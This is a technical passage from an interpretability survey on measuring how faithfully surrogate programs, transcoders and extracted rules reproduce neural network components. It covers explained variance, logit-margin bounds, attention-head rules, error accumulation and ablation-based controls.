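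where $\bar y$ is the component's average output. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that always outputs $\bar y$, and negative for anything worse than that. Some papers report the unexplained fraction instead, which is one minus this value.

A surrogate can score well on one of these two measures and poorly on the other. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of its inputs and 11 on the other half. A surrogate that always outputs 10 has a relative error of only 0.1, but its explained variance is 0 because its output doesn't depend on the input.

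Both measures are averages, so rare failures barely affect them. A surrogate that is exact on 99% of positions and outputs $\bar y$ on the rest will usually explain about 99% of the variance, even if those are the positions that matter most. Both measures also weight errors in every direction equally, although the rest of the network may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others.

### When an error cannot change the decision

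The link between numerical error and decisions is simplest at the logits. Suppose the model's top output is $a$, and its logit $z_a$ leads the second-highest by a margin $m$. As with Somani's folding error, if the program gets every logit right to within $\epsilon$, no gap can shrink by more than $2\epsilon$, so for every other output $j$

$$\hat z_a - \hat z_j \;\ge\; (z_a - \epsilon) - (z_j + \epsilon) \;\ge\; m - 2\epsilon$$

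When $\epsilon$ is less than half the margin, the right-hand side is positive, so the top choice can't change. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) uses the same argument for a language model's next token.

The size of a program's errors on the logits does not determine whether its decision matches the network's. If the program adds 100 to every logit, the mean squared error per logit is 10,000, but the gaps between logits stay the same, so the decision does too. Now suppose a network has two logits, 3.00 and 2.95, and the program's errors are −0.03 and +0.03. The program's logits are 2.97 and 2.98, which reverses their order and changes the decision, even though the mean squared error per logit is only 0.0009.

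Considering only the differences between errors gives a tighter bound. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that the top token cannot change if the margin exceeds the range of the logit errors, which is the largest error minus the smallest. Adding 100 to every logit gives a range of 0. The errors of −0.03 and +0.03 have a range of 0.06, which exceeds the margin of 0.05, so this bound does not rule out a change. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition, which is that the top token changes only if another token's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them.

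If the tester knows the model's margins, the half-margin bound also gives a minimum for top-1 agreement, which is the share of inputs whose margin exceeds $2\epsilon$. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of how rounding affects a language model's choices, measured a median margin of 3.12, with 8.1% of positions at 0.25 or less. On the same text, a surrogate that kept every logit within 0.125 of that model's would agree with it on at least 91.9% of positions. Actual agreement would probably be higher, because errors can change the top choice only if they favor a competing token.

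In the same study, rounding changed decisions almost only at near ties. Of the 296 places where two runs first chose different tokens, 99.7% had a margin of 0.25 or less. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* also compared positions where changing the numerical precision altered the token with positions where it didn't. The margin differed between the two groups by a factor of about 150, while the size of the error inside the network did not separate them. But a surrogate's errors can be much larger than rounding errors and can lean consistently in one direction, so their size should matter more.

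### Errors before the logits

Most components write to the residual stream rather than directly to the logits. For an error in the final vector $h$, taken after the last normalisation, the bound needs one more step. Each output $j$ has an unembedding vector $u_j$, the row of the final matrix that produces its logit, so $z_j = u_j \cdot h$ (a constant added to a logit would make no difference below). An error $\delta$ in $h$ changes the gap between $a$ and $j$ by $(u_a - u_j)\cdot\delta$. The size of this change is at most $\|u_a - u_j\|\,\|\delta\|$, so the decision is safe if

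$$\|\delta\| \;<\; \min_{j \ne a} \frac{z_a - z_j}{\|u_a - u_j\|}$$

Somani's certified radius for the quote circuit is the same calculation for two outputs, except that it limits each entry of the error instead of the error's length. The output with the second-highest logit doesn't always give the smallest ratio, because an output with a lower logit may have an unembedding vector that differs more from $u_a$.

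For example, let two outputs have unembedding vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let $h = (3.0, 2.9)$. The margin is 0.1 and the vectors are $\sqrt 2$ apart, so an error shorter than about 0.071 can't change which output is chosen. An error of $(5, 5)$ is about 100 times longer than that, but it raises both logits equally and leaves the choice the same. An error of $(-0.06, 0.06)$, with length 0.085, does change the choice. Only the part of the error that lies along $u_a - u_j$ affects the choice between $a$ and $j$.

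When the component is earlier in the network, later layers transform its error before it reaches the logits. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) proves a version of the bound that allows for this. If moving a hidden vector by some distance can change any gap by at most $L$ times that distance, then an error shorter than the smallest gap divided by $L$ is safe, provided it stays within the region where $L$ holds. A useful $L$ is hard to find, because a value that covers the worst case through many layers is usually so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

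A surrogate that reconstructs a component less accurately than another can still preserve more of the model's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with pruned layers as surrogates for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. The pruned layers kept only the most active units of the original layer, around 50 per position, and passed the result through a trained linear map. They left substantially more variance unexplained than the transcoders, but gave a lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Adding trained terms reduced the unexplained variance but not the divergence.

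Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. Part of the difference may arise because they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence. Either way, ranking the two surrogates by explained variance would have given the wrong order for how well they preserve the model's predictions.

### Three kinds of rule for an attention head

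Human-readable rules often predict whether a component has detected something, rather than its whole output vector. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived such rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model not trained for conversion.

They describe the vectors inside the model with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. If $h_i$ is the head's input at position $i$, then

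$$h_i \approx \sum_k f_k(h_i)\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $f_k(h_i)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features at most positions. A second SAE describes the head's output $o_t$ at the current position $t$. An output feature with direction $u$ has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot o_t)$.

The head's output is $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{ti} V h_i$, where $w_{ti}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $i$. Replacing $h_i$ with its features gives

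$$u \cdot o_t \;\approx\; \sum_{i \le t} \sum_k w_{ti}\, f_k(h_i)\, s_k, \qquad s_k = u^\top V d_k$$

Making the same substitution in the query-key scores gives

$$w_{ti} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(h_t)\, f_k(h_i)\, a_{qk}\Big), \qquad a_{qk} = (Q d_q)^\top (K d_k)$$

The value score $s_k$ measures how strongly input feature $k$ raises the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score $a_{qk}$ measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current position draws attention to feature $k$ at an earlier position. Both depend only on the weights and the feature directions, so a tester can calculate them without running the model on any text. Friedman and colleagues derive three kinds of rule from these scores.

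A **skip-gram rule** applies when the value score and the attention score are both high. It has the form "$k$, then anything, then $q$", and the output feature activates when the text matches. One feature in the first layer activates at "then" when "If" occurs earlier. For this pair, the value score is 0.139 and the attention score is 0.132, the highest in the feature's list.

An **absence rule** applies when another feature $k'$ attracts more attention than $k$ but has a low or negative value score. One first-layer feature activates at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so it suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://". This happens because attention weights add up to one. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 4 for "://", 5 for "twitter" and 1 for everything else together. Adding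 "twitter" then reduces the share of attention on "://" from 4/5 to 4/10. If the output feature needs that share to be at least half, it no longer activates.

A **counting rule** applies when the head spreads its attention over many positions. If $m$ positions contain a feature with value score 1, $n$ positions contain one with value score −1, and the head attends to all of them equally, then

$$u \cdot o_t = \frac{m - n}{m + n}$$

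which is positive only when the first feature occurs more often. A head can also count a single word against a fixed token at the start of the text. If that token has an exponentiated score of 4 and each copy of the word has 1, then $m$ copies receive $m/(m+4)$ of the attention together, which is 20% for one copy and 50% for four. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small whose activation tends to rise as the word "games" appears more often.

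### Choosing the rules

The SAE for the head's input has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of $q$ and $k$. Friedman and colleagues reduce these to 10,000 by taking the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They then rank the pairs in one of two ways.

The weight-based ranking sorts pairs by the product $a_{qk}\,s_k$. This requires no text, but it can rank pairs highly even if they rarely occur together. For example, the top of the list for the "If ... then" feature includes "Both" followed by the fragment "én".

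The gradient-based ranking uses a small set of example texts. It multiplies each attention score $a_{qk}$ by a number $m_{qk}$, set to 1, and calculates the derivative of the output feature's activation with respect to $m_{qk}$. The importance of the pair $(q, k)$ is this derivative averaged over the examples. A pair that never occurs in the examples gets an importance of zero, whatever its weights.

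Either way, the description of an output feature is a list of skip-gram rules, and it predicts that the feature is active if at least one pair in the list matches the text. Adding a rule can make the description match more texts, but no rule can switch the feature off, so the list can't represent absence or counting.

### Testing the rules on GPT-2 small

For predictions of this yes-or-no kind, the usual measures are precision and recall:

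$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{positions where the rules fire and the feature is active}}{\text{positions where the rules fire}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{positions where the rules fire and the feature is active}}{\text{positions where the feature is active}}$$

The F1 score from the spam example equals $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

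Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features for every attention head in GPT-2 small and randomly selected 100 features per head that were active often enough to test. They report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though they set no minimum F1 for "well". The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than the weight-based ranking, but its precision was lower. Features in later layers had lower scores and needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues point out that the SAE that supplies the input features may be part of the cause.

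A hundred rules per feature is less compact than it sounds, because describing all 2,048 features in each of the 144 heads would take about 29 million rules. The rules are also easiest to read in the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a token. In later layers, $q$ and $k$ are features that must themselves be described, and their descriptions depend on earlier heads and on MLP layers, which the rules leave out.

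The choice of test examples makes the scores higher than they would be on ordinary text. The positive examples are the positions where the feature is most strongly active, and the negative ones are random positions where its activation is zero. The final test uses 50 of each per feature, though the main text describes 100 of each split into two sets and the appendix describes 150 of each split into three. Weak activations never appear, so the test doesn't measure recall on them. Near misses are also rare. Few random passages contain "If" or "then" in the right places, so a rule that fired on every "then" might score almost as well as the correct one. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their test favours recall over precision.

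Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples also affects the score. Suppose a feature is active at 1% of positions in ordinary text, and its rules fire at 90% of the active positions and 5% of the inactive ones. The table shows how these rules score on the two kinds of test.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half active, half inactive | 95% | 90% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary text, 1% active | 15% | 90% | 0.26 |

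On the balanced test, rules that fire at every position would get an F1 of 0.67, so scores should be compared with that rather than with zero.

Rules that never fire get a precision of 1 by convention, since otherwise the calculation would divide by zero. This raises the average. If half of the features have rules that never fire and the other half have a precision of 0.6, the average precision is 0.8. Short lists are the most likely to never fire, so part of the weight-based ranking's advantage in precision may come from this convention. F1 isn't inflated in this way, because rules that never fire have a recall of 0 and therefore an F1 of 0.

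The test also ignores how strong an activation is. A correct prediction that a feature is active counts the same whether its activation is 0.1 or 10, although later layers receive very different vectors in the two cases. So even perfect F1 scores for every feature would not show that the rules reconstruct the head's output. Comparing attention weights directly requires an overlap score instead.

### How common absence rules are

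Friedman and colleagues give several figures for how common absence rules are. In the abstract, they report them in over a fourth of features as early as the first layer. In the introduction, they report that over a third of first-layer skip-gram features have at least one distractor (a feature like "twitter"). In the results section, the figure is "the majority" of skip-gram features, and an appendix chart shows the share rising in higher layers. These can all be true if the first-layer share is a little over a third and the majority refers to all layers together. The definitions also differ slightly. In the results section, they start from the feature with the highest value score and then find the best $q$ for it, while in the appendix they take the pair with the highest product of the two scores.

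All of these figures count features for which a distractor exists in the weights. This criterion is easy to meet, because it requires only one suitable feature among 24,576 with a value score below zero. In actual text, 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and activations were lower in those examples.

Friedman and colleagues tested the effect directly in the first layer by adding one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of a text. The activation fell further with each copy. This is good evidence that the rules need exceptions, but any added word takes some attention away from the other words. Adding a neutral word instead would show how much of the drop is due to the distractor.

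### Sparse layers in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose transformer plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built surrogates for the MLP and attention parts of all 15 layers. They used transcoders for the MLPs and a similar design, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), for attention. The network has one token position per square, and each surrogate has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

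Every surrogate had a relative error below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. The attention surrogates were weakest in the middle layers, which Lin and colleagues attribute to information moving in more complex and nonlinear ways there. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image model, where explained variance was at least 0.96 in the first and last layers but fell to about 0.86 in between.

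If the outputs averaged to zero and all outputs and errors had constant lengths, a relative error of 0.3 would correspond to an explained variance of 0.91. The chess surrogate's explained variance is near 0.6, so its outputs must have a large constant part, or its errors must be much bigger on some squares than on others. These possibilities have different consequences for the choice of move, so the distribution of errors would help as well as the averages.

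Lin and colleagues also wrote rules by hand for 21 features and checked them on up to 1,000 activations each. They swap Friedman and colleagues' definitions of precision and recall. Their precision is the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule, and their recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active. The table shows six of the features.

| Rule for the squares where the feature is active | Activations that satisfy the rule | Squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active |
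|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight stands there | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The model's preferred move ends there | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The model's preferred move starts there | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| A check forces the loss of the player's rook or queen there | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The square has the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |

The middle column matters for interpreting an activation, and the last column matters for a program that has to predict it. A program that switched on the fourth feature wherever the preferred move starts would be wrong more than 98% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute such low values to feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of one concept and so need narrower rules. The 21 features are interpretable ones selected from about 490,000, so their scores are weak evidence about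 the rest.

Reconstruction figures alone don't show whether the network would choose the same move with the surrogates in place. That also depends on the gap between the top two moves' logits, which can be small even when one move is clearly best. In one position that Lin and colleagues study, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives that move a logit of 2.04 and a pawn capture 2.26. It would choose the checkmate if errors raised the first logit and lowered the second by just over 0.11 each.

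### How small errors build up

A test of one component normally gives the surrogate clean inputs, taken from the original model. In a program where every component is a surrogate, each one after the first receives inputs that already contain errors. Suppose layer $l$ adds $F_l(h)$ to the stream, its surrogate adds $\hat F_l(h)$, and the stream already contains an error $e_l$. After the layer, the error is

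$$e_{l+1} = e_l + \big[F_l(h + e_l) - F_l(h)\big] + \big[\hat F_l(h + e_l) - F_l(h + e_l)\big]$$

The stream carries the old error forward. The first bracket is the original layer's response to a wrong input, which even a perfect surrogate would reproduce. The second is the surrogate's new error, which may be larger than in the clean test because the surrogate was not trained on such inputs.

The total error depends heavily on the directions of these errors. Suppose ten layers each add a new error of length $\epsilon$. If the errors point in unrelated directions and the layers don't respond to them, the total is about $3.2\,\epsilon$ long. If they all point the same way, it is $10\,\epsilon$. If each layer also amplifies the incoming error by 10%, it reaches about $16\,\epsilon$. Testing the layers separately could give the same ten good scores in all three cases.

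Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured how errors build up in a four-layer language model. They trained a separate transcoder for each MLP layer to preserve the model's final predictions. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, depending on how many features could be active. Replacing all four at once raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, compared with 0.52 to 0.76 if the effects had simply added up. For larger models, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a result for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several layers. When the transcoders' reconstructions completely replaced the model's activations, the top prediction matched the original on only about half of the prompts.

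Training all the surrogates together reduces the damage, but they may then learn to correct each other's errors instead of copying their own layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on inputs that included earlier errors, the loss rose by as little as 0.32 with all four in place. These transcoders raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when given clean inputs. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised it by as little as 0.18 on clean inputs, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could pass from layer to layer.

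Bushnaq and colleagues' own method divides the model's weight matrices into simple pieces and uses only some of them on each input. It raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests: replacing one layer, replacing all layers but giving each one clean inputs, and replacing all layers and letting errors pass from one to the next. A large difference between the last two tests suggests that the surrogates depend on one another's errors. Rules extracted from such a surrogate would describe its corrections for those errors as well as the original layer's computation.

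## Replacing a component with a program inside the running model

A tester can replace a component with the program and run the whole model. The program computes its result from the current input, and the rest of the model runs as before, using that result in place of the component's. This shows how much the rest of the network depends on what the program gets wrong, which reconstruction tests can't show because they only compare the program with the component.

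The result is hard to interpret without controls, because many networks perform almost as well with a component removed. The test needs at least four runs on the same inputs: the original model, the model with the program installed, the model with the component deleted, and the model with a wrong program, such as one written for a component with a different function. The table gives invented losses for two attention heads.

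| Version of the model | Loss when testing head A | Loss when testing head B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Program installed | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Head deleted | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Wrong program installed | 3.80 | 3.80 |

Both programs raise the loss by 0.05, and both easily beat the wrong program. But deleting head A raises the loss by only 0.06, so a program that contributed nothing would have done almost as well. Deleting head B raises it by 0.50, so the program for head B must supply most of what the model needs from that head. One number expresses the difference:

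$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the program}}{\text{cost of deletion}}$$

Testers can measure the effect of deleting or replacing a component by the increase in loss over the original model or by the number of decisions that change. $R$ is 1 for a perfect replacement, 0 for one that does no better than deletion, and negative for one that does worse. In this example, $R$ is 0.17 for head A and 0.90 for head B. When deletion has almost no effect, a tiny change in the effect of deletion or replacement can change $R$ a lot, so testers should report both effects as well as $R$.

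Deleting the component is a harder control to beat than replacing it with a wrong program, because a wrong program can write misleading vectors to the residual stream, which may do much more damage than writing nothing. Beating the wrong program shows that the model is sensitive to what the component writes, but a program that writes nothing useful can beat it too.

The same problem affects agreement rates. If deleting a component leaves 98% of decisions unchanged, replacing it with a program that contributes nothing also gives 98% agreement with the original model. Agreement on the 2% of inputs where deletion changes the decision is therefore worth reporting separately.

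### Written explanations that did no better than deletion

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace part of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with plain English. They first trained a transcoder for the MLP in the sixth layer. The transcoder had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at any position. A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, based on texts that activated it.

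Paulo and Belrose ran each explanation by giving it to another language model, Llama 3 8B, together with a new text. Llama predicted how active the feature would be at the last token, on a scale from zero to ten. They rescaled the predictions to match the distribution of the feature's true activations, kept the 32 largest, and passed them to the second half of the transcoder, which still consisted of learned weights.

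With every feature predicted this way, the model's loss was similar to its loss with the MLP's output set to zero, so $R$ was close to zero. That loss was about the same as that of an early version of Pythia that had seen only 10–15% of the training data. A model at that stage can already predict text to some extent, but this isn't evidence of partial success, because the model did about as well without the MLP's output. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the features, chosen at random rather than by the quality of their explanations, the result was worse than setting the MLP's output to zero.

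Some of the damage came from the transcoder rather than the explanations. Even with its true activations, the transcoder raised the loss to that of a version of the model trained on 25% of the data. Separating the two effects requires one more run, with the transcoder in place but no explanations.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to false positives. If the predictions were correct for 99% of the inactive features, about 330 features would be wrongly active at each position, ten times the number that should be active. They measured a rate of about 80%, which would mean about 6,500 wrongly active features. Rescaling sets many of these to zero, but it also removes features that Llama had correctly predicted to be active.

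The result depends on the rescaling. A version calibrated with the true distribution beat deletion, and Paulo and Belrose expect that calibrating on ten times as many texts would perform nearly as well. They didn't test this because even 10,000 texts required about 327 million predictions.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues' programs for attention heads did better. For each head, they collected its attention weights on short, simple stories from the TinyStories dataset and kept the largest 2.5%. They summarized these weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write Python functions that take a text and return a full set of attention weights.

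They ran every function and gave a score of zero to any that failed. They then showed the language model the texts on which the top candidate had done best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version scored higher on other texts. The programs for all four models came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150 in total.

The score is intersection over union (IoU). If the head gives weight $A_{ij}$ to position $j$ when computing its output at position $i$, and the program gives $\hat A_{ij}$, then

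$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives three earlier positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding up the smaller of the two weights at each position gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. If the head's weights and the program's weights each add up to one for every position the head attends from, and the program places a share $s$ of the weight where the head does, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$. An IoU of 79% therefore means that the program places about 88% of the weight where the head does.

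The best program for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT, whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, scored lower. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models perform narrower tasks, which are easier to write as programs.

These averages need some caution. In the abstract, Hayes and colleagues give 70% as the highest median of any model, so a mean of 79% for Llama-3B would require the better-fitting half of its heads to average at least 88%. But in an appendix they describe that model's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's matches as stronger, and note that a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%.

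### A high score for a head that does little

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A one-line program that always selects the first token can therefore get a high IoU, even if it misses everything the head contributes.

For example, suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token and 10% on a name earlier in the text. Suppose also that the value matrix maps the first token's vector to zero and the name's vector to $v$. The head then adds $0.1v$ to the residual stream. The one-line program has 90% of its weight in the right place, so its IoU is 0.9/1.1, or 82%, which is above the mean for any of the models. But it adds zero to the stream, as deleting the head would.

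The example works because such a program replaces only the attention pattern and leaves the head's value matrix $V$ unchanged. A program that always selects the previous token therefore describes where the head reads but not what it copies, which could be the token's identity, its part of speech or something else. Exporting the whole head as a program would also require a readable description of $V$.

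Some programs may also be less transparent than their length suggests, because the functions could call the language-processing libraries spaCy and NLTK. SpaCy's grammatical parser is itself a trained neural network, so a single line that calls it can involve a lot of unexplained computation.

For nearly every head, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues scored each head against all the programs for its model, and the head's own program scored highest for only six of 144 heads in GPT-2 (4.2%) and one of 704 in TinyLlama (0.1%). Choosing from all the programs instead of using the head's own raised the mean IoU by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama.

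The program that the language model wrote for a particular head usually predicted that head less well than a program it wrote for some other head. This is no problem if the goal is only to predict attention weights, since a general program such as "attend mostly to the first token" can fit many heads well. It is more of a problem for explaining what a particular head does, and a program that fits many heads equally well can't explain how they differ.

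### The cost of replacing a quarter of the heads

Hayes and colleagues then installed the best programs in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B and measured perplexity on TinyStories. They replaced the heads with the highest IoU first, so the first quarter contains the heads that programs fit best. That quarter is 36 heads in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B. Perplexity would probably rise more if a random quarter were replaced, and it might also rise more on text unlike the stories used to write the programs.

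Hayes and colleagues summarise the effect of replacing 25% of heads across the three models as "as low as a 16% average perplexity increase". "As low as" means that 16% is the lowest value among the three models, not the average across them. The paper plots a curve for each model but gives no other numbers for this point, so readers can infer only that the increase was at least 16% in the other two. A 16% rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.15.

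In the wrong-program control, each head received a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by over 1,000% before 10% of the heads had been replaced. Deleting the heads did far less damage, so deletion is a much harder control to beat.

In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads degraded the model more than replacing them with programs at every level Hayes and colleagues tested, which is good evidence that the programs supply something the models use. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement were indistinguishable for roughly the first quarter of heads, so the small effect of replacing those heads is no evidence that their programs are right. Hayes and colleagues think most of these heads are attention sinks whose contribution the model hardly needs. The programs did better than deletion only for the heads that came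 later. If the wrong-program control had been the only one, the TinyLlama programs would have looked successful from the start.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower the scores. But in GPT-2, deleting the same heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half of the heads were gone. In TinyLlama, the scores for deletion and replacement diverged after about a third.

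The question sets were therefore a less sensitive test than perplexity, which had distinguished the GPT-2 programs from deletion at every level. Neither test measures agreement with the original model, which would require comparing the two models' answers one by one.

### When the model has another route

Deleting a component may have little effect because the component does little, or because the model has a bypass, another route to the same decision. Somani found a bypass when he audited the two heads he had replaced with programs in his GPT-2-sized model, using the same 1,280 quote-closing prompts as in his formal proof.

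The model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts (98.1%) with both heads deleted. It chose correctly on 710 with the whole selected circuit deleted, not far above the 640 it would get by always choosing the same quote. The circuit as a whole therefore mattered, but the two heads were almost unnecessary. The table compares the programs with deletion at each stage.

| Stage | Correct with the programs in place | Correct with the programs deleted |
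|---|---|---|
| Programs installed, no further training | 1,257 | 1,256 |
| After retraining the whole model | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| After training only the program heads' value and output matrices | 1,280 | 1,256 |

With programs replacing the two heads and no further training, the model got 98.2% of the choices right, only slightly better than with the heads deleted. The heads mattered on 24 prompts, and the model with the programs got 23 of those wrong. If the original model was right on every prompt, $R$ is $1 - 23/24$, or about 4%.

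Somani next retrained the whole model to correct the remaining errors. He added penalties meant to make the model depend on the programs, but two attempts of 10,000 steps each did not produce the exact behaviour. After he fixed a bug and also trained on the full model's choices, the model was right on all 1,280 prompts. Deleting both programs then changed none of its choices. Training had extended the bypass to the last 24 prompts, and the penalties had reduced the margins without changing which quote scored highest.

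Gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the loss, whether or not this makes the model rely on the program. Here, a route that already handled 98% of the prompts needed only a small improvement. Somani saw the same thing in his model with about 8,000 parameters. Ordinary retraining brought the KL divergence down to $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$, yet the model still worked without the program. When he penalised the model for working without each replaced head, the computation moved to another head. The model came to depend on the programs only after he penalised it for working under single and joint deletions, then replaced the new head with a program as well.

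For the larger model, Somani switched to what he calls constrained calibration. He froze every parameter outside the two program heads and recorded hashes to show that none had changed. Let $\theta$ be the frozen parameters, $\phi$ the trainable ones inside the program heads, and $M_{\text{del}}$ the model with both heads' contributions set to zero. The trainable parameters affect the output only through those contributions, so

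$$M_{\text{del}}(x;\, \theta, \phi_{\text{after}}) = M_{\text{del}}(x;\, \theta, \phi_{\text{before}}) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Training therefore can't create a new bypass or improve the old one. It doesn't change what the model can do without the programs, so the last row of the table still has 1,256.

Training just two numbers, one to scale each program head's output, was enough for the model to get every prompt right. Somani kept a version with trained value and output matrices in those heads because it had the lowest perplexity of the three versions he tried. Its perplexity of 25.57 was still 3.6% higher than the model's before he installed the programs.

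Constrained calibration does not remove the existing bypass. In the finished model, deleting both programs changes the choice on only 24 of the 1,280 prompts, or fewer than 2%. The small circuit that Somani formally verified excludes the bypass and depends much more on its remaining program. Deleting that program leaves only 640 prompts correct.

A bypass also limits what deletion can show about the original component. Later layers sometimes compensate for a missing head, so a head may contribute to the usual computation even if deleting it changes no decision. When deletion has no effect, the tester can't use final decisions on these inputs to distinguish a good program from a bad one. The tester then needs either inputs on which deletion changes the decision or a test that also disables the bypass.

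### The choice of deletion method

A component can be deleted in several ways. **Zero ablation** replaces its output with zeros. **Mean ablation** replaces it with the component's average output over some set of texts. **Resample ablation** replaces it with the component's output on another input. The program's advantage over deletion can depend heavily on which method the tester chooses.

The earlier example of a component that outputs 9 or 11 equally often shows why. A program that always outputs 10 is wrong by 1 each time, while zero ablation is wrong by 9 or 11. The program looks far better than zero ablation, even though it ignores the input. Mean ablation would also output 10, so the program has no advantage over it.

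In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. A head that always attends to that position therefore writes the same vector at every later position. Hayes and colleagues compared their attention programs with zero ablation, so part of the programs' advantage in GPT-2 and Llama-3B could come from restoring this constant vector. Mean ablation would help test this, as would installing the same first-token program in every head.

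Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter when testing circuits. Their main example is a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit's score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names when everything outside the circuit is ablated, as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. The original researchers reported a score of 87%.

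Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed only the test. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the gap between the names grew when they ablated the rest of the model, so the excluded parts had been reducing it. A negative score means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

Several choices moved the score in a consistent direction:

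- Ablating individual connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Changing a component's output affects everything that reads it, whereas changing a connection affects only one later component.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions that the circuit leaves out.
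- Using more texts to calculate the mean gave higher scores.

The original researchers described their circuit as connections at particular positions. Testing it in that form matches their claim most closely, but gave a median score well over 100%.

The result even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The percentages for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average and still be far off on many prompts.

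Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to explain why no single ablation method is right for every purpose. The model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries each token's position to an attention head. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so the connection looks necessary. Resample ablation replaces the value with one from another string, where the positions are the same, so the output doesn't change and the connection looks unnecessary. Which answer is right depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

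Comparing a program with zero ablation gives it credit for everything the component supplies, including what stays the same on all inputs, while comparing it with mean ablation gives it credit only for what varies across the chosen texts. Running both comparisons shows how much of the program's value comes from a constant, which anyone could supply without understanding the component.

When a test ablates nearly everything, it also helps to compare the remaining components with randomly chosen ones. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, traced the individual MLP units and attention channels on which next-token predictions depend. In his main model, eight of them were enough to produce a prediction when he set all the others at that position to zero, but eight random ones were not enough for any of 115 predictions. The result doesn't show whether eight would also be enough if the others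 took mean or resampled values instead.

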